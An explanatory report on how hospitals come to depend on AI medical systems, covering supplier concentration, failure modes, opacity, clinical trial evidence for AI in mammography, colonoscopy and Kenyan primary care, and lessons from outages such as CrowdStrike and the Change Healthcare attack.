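# Dependence on AI medical systems and AI-computed treatment

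## What does it mean for health care to depend on an AI system?

An AI medical system is machine-learning software that informs or makes decisions about a patient's care. In machine learning, engineers use a training procedure to derive the program's rules from past cases, such as thousands of X-rays labelled by radiologists, rather than writing each rule themselves. Hospitals use such software to read scans, flag patients who may be deteriorating, draft notes and calculate doses.

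A fracture detector is an ordinary example. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department where a commercial product sorted each child's X-ray into definite fracture, possible fracture or no fracture, and showed the result beside the original image.

Much of this software is decision support, which advises a clinician, who makes the decision. At Penda Health in Kenya, for example, a tool called AI Consult uses the patient's electronic record to give clinicians recommendations during the visit. An autonomous system's decisions take effect without a clinician approving each one first. An eye-screening camera in a general practice would be autonomous if its software decided whether to refer a patient with diabetes to a specialist and no doctor read the photograph.

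AI-computed treatment is a dose, plan or product that an algorithm calculates for one patient from that patient's data, such as an insulin dose that a pump's controller calculates from the wearer's glucose readings. The term applies whether a nurse approves the dose, which makes the system "decision support", or the pump delivers it without approval, which makes the decision "autonomous".

### Use and dependence

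A hospital depends on an AI system if losing it overnight would make care materially worse because staff, skills or procedures can no longer replace it in time. If the hospital could still treat the same patients safely the next day, it uses the system but does not depend on it.

The test is whether care would still be safe without the system, not whether it would be as good. Losing any useful tool makes work slower or somewhat less accurate. Health care depends on a system when, without it, patients would be harmed or go untreated because nobody could do the work the old way.

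In the fracture study, physicians used the detector without depending on it. The researchers switched it on only every second day, and hard-drive failures, accidental server shutdowns and firewall trouble made it unavailable on about 16 study days. Physicians kept full control of diagnosis throughout and went on examining children without it. But the off days also kept those physicians in practice, so the study provides little evidence about a department that has used a detector every day for years.

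An AI model can suddenly become unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the AI company received an export-control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and had to disable two of its models for all customers. Both were foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other firms build separate products. The company's other models stayed available, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that users worldwide could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. A product built only on Fable 5 would have been unable to run for almost three weeks.

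An earlier case comes closer to health care, although it involved a health agency and not patients. The US Department of Health and Human Services gave all its staff access to Anthropic's Claude in December 2025 and announced in late February 2026 that it would disable Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. It did so because of a presidential order that followed Anthropic's contract dispute with the Defense Department, not because of how well the software worked. The department had substitutes for general office work, and by the following Monday it was telling employees to use ChatGPT or Gemini, according to a Reuters report, CNA's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*.

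Work built around Claude was harder to move. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the department, had an internal tool for speeding up product reviews that was originally based on Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, one anonymous FDA employee estimated on the day of the decision that it would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". By October the department was planning a contract without competitive bidding to keep Claude running for its workforce, Bruce (2026) reported in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*.

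### How dependence forms

Hospitals seldom decide to become dependent. They get there by steps, each of which can be sensible.

An AI tool starts out optional and then becomes routine. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, covers AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In it, the chief medical information officer of Boston Children's Hospital calls the scribe "an optional tool" but also says that his emergency doctors now rarely work without it.

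Managers then plan staffing and training around the tool. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used AI scribes most saved more than half an hour of work a day. If a manager fills that time with another patient rather than leaving it to the doctor, the clinic cannot go back to typing notes without cancelling an appointment. Clinics may come to depend on AI for advice in a similar way. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, 13 Kenyan clinicians said that AI Consult had cut the time they spent seeking second opinions from colleagues. A clinic short of staff has good reason to want that saving, but it may then be less able to fall back on colleagues' advice when the tool is unavailable.

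The final step is the loss of the fallback, the staffed and rehearsed way of giving care when the AI is unavailable or distrusted. Hospitals have long had a fallback for their record systems. Nurses and physicians in *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* describe waiting, then writing on paper, then copying everything into the computer after the shift. Paper works because it can hold the same information as the record, but it cannot interpret a scan. The fallback for software that interprets is a person who can still do so, and *Not Replaced, but Reinvented* therefore argues that medical schools should train students to practise both with and without AI.

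In *Potential downsides of healthcare's growing dependence on AI*, Perez illustrates the problem with a television drama. Staff in an emergency department shut down their computers after a ransomware attack, and the younger ones panic. The department manages because two senior colleagues know how to work without computers and get everyone onto whiteboards and paper charts. Perez asks whether hospitals could recover from an AI outage in the same way.

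### The layers behind one recommendation

A recommendation on a screen is the final output of a chain of systems. For example, an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might come from a product that uses a foundation model to interpret the doctor's free-text notes.

| Layer | Contribution to the alert | Example of a fault | Hospital's position |
|---|---|---|---|
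| Patient data | Temperature, blood results, dictated notes | A transcription error changes a medical term | Controls part of it |
| Health-record system | Collects the data and passes them on | The record freezes or sends old values | Direct contract |
| Clinical product | Calculates the risk and displays the alert | The alarm threshold is set badly | Direct contract, or a feature of the record system |
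| Foundation model | Interprets the free text | The supplier replaces or withdraws the model | Often no contract |
| Cloud host | Runs the software and stores the data | An outage or a cyberattack | Often no contract, if the product's vendor rents the host |

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or corrupts the whole service because nothing else can do its work. It can be in any of these rows, and often it is not the AI itself. An engineer in *Public health intelligence-ready blueprint for strengthening community resilience*, a study of large Chinese hospitals, recalled that one broken fibre halted the information systems for more than 20 minutes on a Monday. The fault can also be outside the machine that treats the patient. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (2026) describes how a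 2021 incident at Elekta, a supplier of radiotherapy technology, disrupted a cloud-based oncology information system and interrupted radiation treatment at several health-care organisations without any direct compromise of the treatment equipment.

Software that runs inside the hospital doesn't depend on a cloud host, but it has new points of failure. The fracture detector ran on a local server, and all its reported outages came from the hospital's own hardware and network.

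Faults in different layers of an AI system look alike from the bedside. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of user complaints about AI services by Ookla, a firm that monitors internet performance. Complaints exceeded ten times a service's normal volume on six days between January and March 2025 and on 51 days in the same months of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The complaints came from users of all kinds, so they do not measure hospital downtime. The more useful finding for a hospital is that what users took for a failed platform could have started in the application, the login service, the cloud or the network routing.

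The hospital also has the least standing with suppliers in the lower layers. Insurance Thought Leadership's opinion piece *Epic's AI Road Map Should Concern Insurers* describes one such chain, in which Epic, a large vendor of health-record systems, relies on Microsoft for its AI, and Microsoft relies on OpenAI. It calls the insurer that buys from Epic a "third-order customer", with no direct relationship to the firm that sets the prices. The piece is mostly about bargaining power, but a hospital in that position would also have no contractual right to ask OpenAI why an output changed. Health-ISAC, through which health-care organisations share security information, recommends assessing the suppliers behind the direct vendor and writing model updates and incident reporting into contracts, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply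 Chain Oversight*. These measures help, but a vendor cannot reliably promise notice of changes that its own supplier makes without telling it.

A hospital that buys AI products from two vendors may still depend on a single foundation model, because both products may run on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names health care among the sectors where a small number of models underpin many applications. It adds that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. The result can be a shared failure, in which one fault affects many hospitals or patients at once.

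### Four ways to fail

An outage is the easiest failure to notice in an AI system, but it can still do harm when decisions are time-sensitive. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* points to decisions such as when to transfer an embryo. If a cloud-based tool goes down, staff have to revert to a manual protocol, so the clinic needs a written one.

A system can also keep running while repeating the same mistake wherever the same circumstances arise. In *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Beam and colleagues (2022) describe a 2015 case in which researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. The hospital data were accurate, but patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved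 their survival. The researchers caught the error. If hospitals had used the model for triage, some of their sickest patients might have been sent to less intensive care.

An error that affects one patient barely changes the software's average accuracy, so only a person who looks at that patient is likely to find it. For example, somebody mistypes a weight, or a glucose sensor drifts, and the software correctly calculates a dose from the wrong numbers. An error that affects a small group leaves a pattern, but one that is easy to miss. An embryo-scoring model trained on patients aged 28 to 38 may do worse for women over 40, and each poor result will look like bad luck until somebody compares the results.

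An AI system can change unnoticed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital in which one company supplies the health record, another a speech-to-text program for dictated notes, and a third a sepsis model that reads the record. The speech-to-text company releases an update that improves its program overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. Slightly wrong notes enter the record, the sepsis model underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond more slowly to them. Hospitals then drop the sepsis model. Its maker may not know that the speech-to-text company exists, and a replacement model that reads the same notes could fail in the same way.

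A model's predictions can become less accurate even if no company releases anything new. Chen and colleagues explain that a model learns from how clinicians practised in the past. Once clinicians rely on the model, they practise differently, and its predictions fit the new practice less well. Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026) argue in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, that local monitoring may not reveal the cause. One hospital may see only part of a problem that becomes clear when several compare their results.

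### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque when a user or assessor cannot find out how it reached its output or on what evidence it was approved. Opacity has at least four causes, which need different remedies, though people often speak of a "black box" as if there were only one.

Trade secrecy is a matter of choice and contract. Hopkins and colleagues note that reliance on proprietary services can prevent anyone from tracing a fault beyond a single company. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would do much less about model complexity. *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* observes that the logic of deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, is often difficult or impossible for physicians and technical staff to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that systems built on hand-written rules are easier to audit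 but often less accurate, so a hospital that insists on a readable model may miss more diagnoses.

Missing evidence is a separate problem, since even an entirely secret and incomprehensible system can have been tested in good trials. The HealthDay article of May 2026 quotes Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, as saying that the United States has no federal safeguard to vet AI scribes. Abridge, which makes one of the scribes, says that it tests each version and monitors clinicians' corrections. Such evidence is useful to a hospital only to the extent that the company shares it. Proposed federal rules would remove transparency requirements for AI and the requirement that developers test health-record software with doctors and nurses.

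Unannounced updates make even good evidence about an AI system out of date. Hopkins and colleagues describe how a change to an underlying model can introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing about the change or being able to reverse it. A trial of last year's version is then evidence about a system the hospital no longer has. The hospital needs notice of each update and a version number for the system it is using.

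### Override of a case and of a service

A clinician can override an AI system in a single case by rejecting or changing its output, as when a doctor disagrees with a "no fracture" label and orders a cast. An institution can override the system for a whole service by switching it off.

*Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* calls for explicit mechanisms for clinicians to contest a recommendation without penalty, and for systems that default to a safe mode under human control when their performance degrades. Overriding individual recommendations works for errors confined to one patient. A model that is wrong for everyone or has quietly changed should be switched to safe mode, because relying on overrides would require hundreds of clinicians to each notice the same fault separately.

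Overriding an AI system can also harm patients, as when a doctor rejects a correct reading or a hospital turns off a tool that is more accurate than its staff. Chen and colleagues warn against dismissing a system for being imperfect when people are imperfect too.

To override a system at the service level, a hospital must also be able to switch it off. Hopkins and colleagues note that suppliers may bundle their models, so that a hospital can remove a faulty one only by abandoning the whole package. The hospital also needs a fallback. If it fails the overnight test, its managers may keep the system running even when they know it is giving bad advice, because stopping it would leave more patients without safe care.

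## How much care already relies on AI, and on how few suppliers?

There appears to be no public count of the hospitals that would fail the overnight test. The available figures measure use, by counting the doctors who say they work with AI, the products a regulator has authorised, or the hospitals a vendor says it has reached. Use has clearly grown fast, but these figures don't show whether hospitals have become dependent on AI, because they don't measure what each hospital has kept in reserve.

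### Use by doctors, hospitals and patients

Most US doctors now use AI in some part of their work. In the American Medical Association's own survey, 81% used it professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, and the average number of uses per doctor rose from 1.1 to 2.3 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*).

The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that the 1,692 doctors surveyed took part voluntarily, so keen users of AI may have been more likely to answer. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes the figure as covering "awareness or use" of AI, and TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives different numbers for the 2026 survey, 72% of 2,051 doctors.

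No single use is nearly as common as the total suggests. The most common is summarizing medical research and standards of care, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, and Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* puts it at 39% of doctors. A doctor who loses such a tool can go back to reading journals and guidelines. Writing up visits is another leading use. Mint reported in January 2026 that one internist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, who used to spend two to three hours on records after work, now spends half an hour checking the AI's notes.

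Mint cites a survey in which 27% of US health systems (organisations that own groups of hospitals and clinics) were paying for commercial AI licences, three times the rate across the economy. Epic, which sells medical record software, said that about 1,000 hospitals used its tool for drafting appeals to insurers and that its tool for drafting replies to patients had reached roughly 1,700. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California use an older kind of predictive software that scores every inpatient's risk each hour. Doctors still make the medical decisions in nearly all of these uses, though pilots in Utah let software do some prescribing.

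The best US record of AI sold as a medical device is the FDA's public list. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026. The FDA granted 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the total are in radiology. Makers often get new versions of the same product authorised, so Alshahrani estimates that the entries correspond to 1,195 distinct devices.

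An authorisation allows a product to be sold but does not show that any hospital bought it. The list also undercounts health-care AI because the FDA regulates only a subset of it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. General chatbots are not in that subset.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that more than 40 million people a day use it for health information, according to ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that investigates patient safety. "Health information" could range from a question about vitamins to a decision about going to hospital. ECRI ranked misuse of chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026, partly because nobody has validated them for health care. One chatbot wrongly told ECRI's testers that a surgical electrode could go over the patient's shoulder blade, where it might have caused burns.

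Clinics and hospitals outside the United States use AI on ordinary patients too. Penda Health, the Kenyan network that uses AI Consult, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than 1,000 visits a day (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). In Sweden, researchers in the national breast-screening programme used AI to sort the mammograms of about 53,000 women. Four Danish centres used AI for colonoscopies in alternate fortnights. These figures come from one company and two trials, so they don't show how widely AI is used in any of these countries.

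### Suppliers, layer by layer

Three vendors supplied the record systems of 80.3% of US acute-care hospitals in 2025. Epic had 43.7% of these hospitals, Oracle Health 21.9% and MEDITECH 14.7%, according to data from KLAS Research, a firm that tracks health-care software, reported in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. Epic's customers also tend to be large. In 2024 it had 42.3% of hospitals but 54.9% of beds, according to KLAS figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*.

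Large hospital groups seldom change records vendor. Only two US health systems with more than ten hospitals made an organisation-wide purchase decision in 2025, and both chose Epic. According to TechTarget, KLAS attributes the slow year partly to hospitals spending on AI and efficiency tools instead. Records vendors can sell them those tools too. Epic's message-drafting tool reached its 1,700 hospitals as a feature of the system they already used.

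Two hospitals that share a vendor can run separate copies of the same record system, so one copy can crash without the other. The vendor is still a single point of failure if it sends a faulty update to both.

Elsewhere the market for record systems is more regional. Pennic (2026), summarising KLAS's global report, writes that the big vendors selling across several regions won only 34% of the hospitals that chose a system, and that buyers favoured local suppliers. That percentage covers new contracts, not the systems hospitals already have.

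Clinical AI products look far less concentrated, at least on the FDA's list. Alshahrani sorted the authorisations into 559 groups of related companies. More than half of the groups held a single authorisation, and the ten largest together held 27.7%. A standard way to express this is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market with many small suppliers scores close to zero. Alshahrani's result for AI devices is 133.5. The same sum for the three US record vendors alone is about 2,600:

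43.7² + 21.9² + 14.7² ≈ 2,605

The two scores are not quite comparable, because the vendors' score is based on shares of hospitals and the device makers' score on shares of authorisations. If most hospitals bought from the same three or four device makers, the market would be much more concentrated than the score of 133.5 indicates. Nobody seems to publish how many hospitals use each clinical AI product, so the leading products cannot be ranked by use.

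Authorisations for AI inside scanners are concentrated among a few manufacturers, an exception to the scattered pattern. Alshahrani found 399 authorisations for imaging equipment such as ultrasound, CT and MRI machines, and seven large manufacturers held 72.2% of them. The AI in these machines typically reconstructs the image, removes noise or positions the patient. Radiographers and radiologists may not notice it as they would a separate program, although Alshahrani notes that nobody has studied this directly. A hospital could therefore rely on AI in every scan it takes without ever recording a decision to use it.

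No regulator or market researcher appears to publish market shares for the foundation models or cloud hosts that medical products use. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* states that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, the type of foundation model behind ChatGPT. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is weak evidence for that, because in 2025 the agency was still encouraging makers to include information in their public summaries that would let it identify such devices in a future version. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* notes that the agency also omitted most of what makers had submitted.

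Much of the software that runs on foundation models is not on the FDA's list. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) describes a growing number of health products built on licensed models or cloud AI services that the seller does not control. It advises investors to ask whether the supplier could discontinue the model, restrict its use in health care or cut off access after a change in law.

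Penda is unusually open about its suppliers. Korom and colleagues disclose that AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, inside a cloud-hosted record system. They built the tool by giving written instructions to a general model, without training it further, so that Penda could switch to another company's model. This protects Penda against losing one supplier, but Penda would still have to test the replacement, since a different model may give different advice from the same instructions.

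OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, and it is two steps up the supply chain from Epic, as described in the previous section. A Nairobi clinic, a US hospital and a patient at home may therefore all be relying on one firm's models, though three examples are too few to estimate its market share.

### Why reliance grows

Medical care without AI does a great deal of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the US estimates. About 5% of adults who visit outpatient clinics, or some 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. Across all settings, about 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled because of one. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of that serious harm, so software that flagged a short list of diseases could in principle prevent a lot of it.

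#### Mammography

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. They later excluded 19, leaving 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

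The AI scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A human therefore still read every scan, and the saving came from fewer second readings.

Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44.2%. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

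Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if some of them would have caused trouble later. The trial therefore also measured interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial did not establish the 12% cut claimed in AusDoc's headline, because the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which fits both a sizeable fall and a modest rise. It did show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, which is a very good result for a method that removes almost half of the reading work.

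It is still unknown whether AI-supported screening saves lives. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. It also tested only one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so its results may not apply to later versions or competing products. Programmes that already use one reader per scan also have no second reading to cut.

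#### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, AI marks suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of success is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. Sánchez reports that Repici and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 685 patients at several centres, in which AI raised that share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a similar gain among 795 patients in Denmark, from 46.6% to 59.1%. Their design was weaker because the centres alternated two weeks with the AI on and two weeks with it off, so appointment dates decided patients' groups and staff knew who was in which. Nearly all the extra adenomas were 5 mm or smaller, and detection of larger ones, which matter more, did not differ significantly.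 As with mammography, neither trial followed patients long enough to count cancers or deaths.

#### Primary care in Kenya

The mammography and colonoscopy trials took place in health systems with plenty of specialists by world standards. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask.

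AI Consult gives clinicians a kind of second opinion. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell the clinician may ignore, or a red alert the clinician must read before continuing. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that after she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect.

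Penda has studied the tool twice, with somewhat different results. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult in 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. However, patients reported no significant difference in whether they felt better. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model, and most of the others worked for Penda.

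Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, led by researchers from outside both companies, at Penda's 16 clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult, because a clinician who had just seen the tool's advice would probably remember it when treating the next patient. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and a panel of experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

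Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. Their best reading is that AI Consult prevented between zero and 13 failures per 1,000 patients, though it may have caused one. The notes were clearly better with AI, and reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate.

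The trial does not settle whether better notes help patients. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which made any improvement harder to detect. They calculate that a study of rarer outcomes, such as death or hospital admission, would need more than 100,000 patients. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so its care was probably better to begin with than in many public or rural clinics. The tool might do more good in those clinics, or unreliable power and connections might limit its use.

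Low cost is another reason to expect wider use. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient, and the AI group spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics. These figures exclude staff time, computers and support, but few medical interventions have running costs that low.

#### Staff and time

Richer countries are short of staff as well. Dr Lång, one of the MASAI researchers, said there could be a strong case for using AI widely in screening if later results are favourable, "especially as we face staff shortages" (Medical Dialogues, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*). Mint reports that hospitals in the United States face persistent staff shortages and an ageing population. Northwestern's head of emergency radiology has hundreds of patients waiting, any of whom could be dying. With AI, he finishes an X-ray report in about 45 seconds, down from a previous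 best of 75.

AI can also monitor patients when no clinician is looking. Kaiser's hourly scores prompt staff to re-examine people who are getting worse, and Mint cites a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found the system saves more than 500 lives a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, a hospital that refused such a tool because dependence on it might cause harm later would lose patients whom the tool could have saved.

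### Convenient uses and dependent ones

The overnight test separates these uses quite well, although several could move from one group to the other as staffing changes.

| Use | If the AI stopped overnight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | Doctors read journals and guidelines | Convenient |
| Drafts of messages and insurance appeals | Staff write their own, more slowly | Convenient |
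| Automated notes | Doctors type again | Convenient, unless the clinic has filled the saved time with patients |
| AI Consult at Penda | Clinical officers decide alone | Convenient at the time of the trial |
| Polyp detection | The examination goes ahead, and doctors miss more small growths | Convenient while doctors keep their own skill |
| Hourly risk scores | Nobody can score every patient by hand | Dependent if wards have dropped their own checks |
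| Chatbot advice for people without a clinic | They have nobody else to ask | Possibly dependent |
| AI sorting of mammograms | Every scan needs two readers again | Dependent once the programme has cut its readers |

For some of the convenient uses, there is direct evidence of how clinicians manage without the tool. Mint reports that Mount Sinai in New York paused Epic's message-drafting tool after a few weeks because doctors found that the drafts needed too much rewriting, and they went back to writing replies themselves. At Penda, half of the clinical officers in the trial had no AI, and their patients did about as well as those of the officers who had it. That comparison covers less than three months, in clinics where everyone had recently practised without the tool. It may not hold for clinicians who have never worked without AI, and there is some evidence from colonoscopy that unassisted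 skill can fade.

Kaiser's system is harder to classify. Nurses can still take vital signs and call for help without it, as they did before, so losing it would not leave patients unwatched. But if managers have since cut back nurses' rounds, or nurses have learned to wait for the alert, hospitals may no longer be able to go back to the old way of spotting a patient who is getting worse. An outsider cannot tell from the number of lives the system saves whether either change has happened.

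Patients who use chatbots as a substitute for professional advice may have the least to fall back on if the chatbot goes offline. ECRI expects higher costs and closures of hospitals and clinics to push more patients towards chatbots. It is less clear whether losing the chatbot would make their care worse, because its advice is unvalidated and sometimes dangerous.

AI-supported mammography comes closest to meeting the test outright, because it is effective. If a programme needs 44.2% fewer readings, it can manage with far fewer radiologists, and it will be under pressure to do so in a shortage. If it then lost the AI, returning to double reading would require about 1.8 times as many readings as its staff had been doing. A short outage would cause little harm, since screening can wait a few days. If the AI were withdrawn for months, the programme would have to either let the queue grow or give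 every woman a single reading without the AI that made single reading safe.

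## What happens to patients when a shared system stops?

Nobody appears to have measured what happens to patients when hospitals suddenly lose an AI system they depend on. Most of the measured cases are outages of ordinary hospital IT, such as record systems, laboratory software and billing networks, so they are evidence only by analogy. They could overstate the harm of losing an AI system, because a ransomware attack can take away records, scans and telephones together, which is far worse than losing one program that reads mammograms. They could also understate it, because an attack usually hits one hospital or hospital group, whose patients can go elsewhere, whereas the failure of a widely used AI model could hit all the neighbouring hospitals at once.

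### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software, Falcon, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each computer in person, which took some organisations days.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on US hospitals from outside the hospitals' networks. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they had a baseline for comparison. Every three hours, their program contacted the public addresses of hospitals that used Epic's record system and counted how many responded. It flagged a disruption when the count differed by at least two standard deviations from the hospital's norm over the previous two weeks. A separate scan, every two and a half hours, tested the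 connection points through which Epic records exchange data with other software.

The scans found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Only 93 hospitals showed up in both scans, so either scan alone would have missed many. Failures of the Epic connection points rose from an average of six a day in the two weeks before the outage to 128 on the day it happened. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours.

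Four researchers then worked out what each of the 1,098 affected services did, mainly by visiting its web address and reading the page's source code. They classed 239 (21.8%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring systems and portals where staff view records and scans. Another 169 supported operations such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. A further 631 either were unrelated to patient care or could not be identified.

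Tully and colleagues had no data on patients' outcomes, so none of this shows whether any patient was harmed. They also had no confirmation from inside the hospitals, where staff may have found a way to keep working. Their scans cannot easily detect services that run in the cloud, so an outage of a cloud-based AI product could be especially hard to detect this way. As far as they know, no US organisation can monitor the availability of the country's health-care technology in near real time.

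### The Change Healthcare attack

Unlike the CrowdStrike update, the attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did not disable hospitals' own computers, but it still disrupted care across the United States. Change is a clearinghouse owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It passes claims, payments and other transactions between insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies that treat patients. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. On 21 February, the ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat encrypted much of Change's system.

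The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, surveyed its field less than three weeks later and received nearly 1,000 responses. AHA (2024) reports that 74% of hospitals saw a direct impact on patient care, and nearly 40% had patients who struggled to get care because insurers' approvals came late. These percentages are probably higher than the true national figures, because the hospitals that answered may have been the worst affected and the association had an interest in showing the damage.

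NCPA's *Addendum* (2024), a pharmacy trade association's collection of pharmacists' accounts from North Carolina, reports that the delays left many patients without life-saving medicines and that others paid far more than usual because the pharmacy could not process the financial help they relied on. The accounts are anecdotal, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of deaths.

In the AHA survey, 67% of hospitals also said that switching from Change to another clearinghouse was difficult or very difficult. A third of hospitals said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. McDill (2025) reports in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* that federal relief failed to reach hundreds of rural and unaffiliated hospitals. A hospital that loses an AI supplier may have the same difficulty switching, even if its own systems are working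 properly.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best study of deaths, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), links a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

Attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural than others, so simply comparing them with the rest of the country would be unfair. But Neprash and colleagues found that no hospital characteristic consistently predicted the timing of an attack. They therefore compared hospitals under attack with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, as they explain in an appendix.

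*The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), which reproduces a published abstract, reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. Including later arrivals could distort this comparison, because ambulances may take the sickest new patients elsewhere once an attack is known. The increase is relative, so if three in 100 such patients would normally die, about four in 100 would die during an attack.

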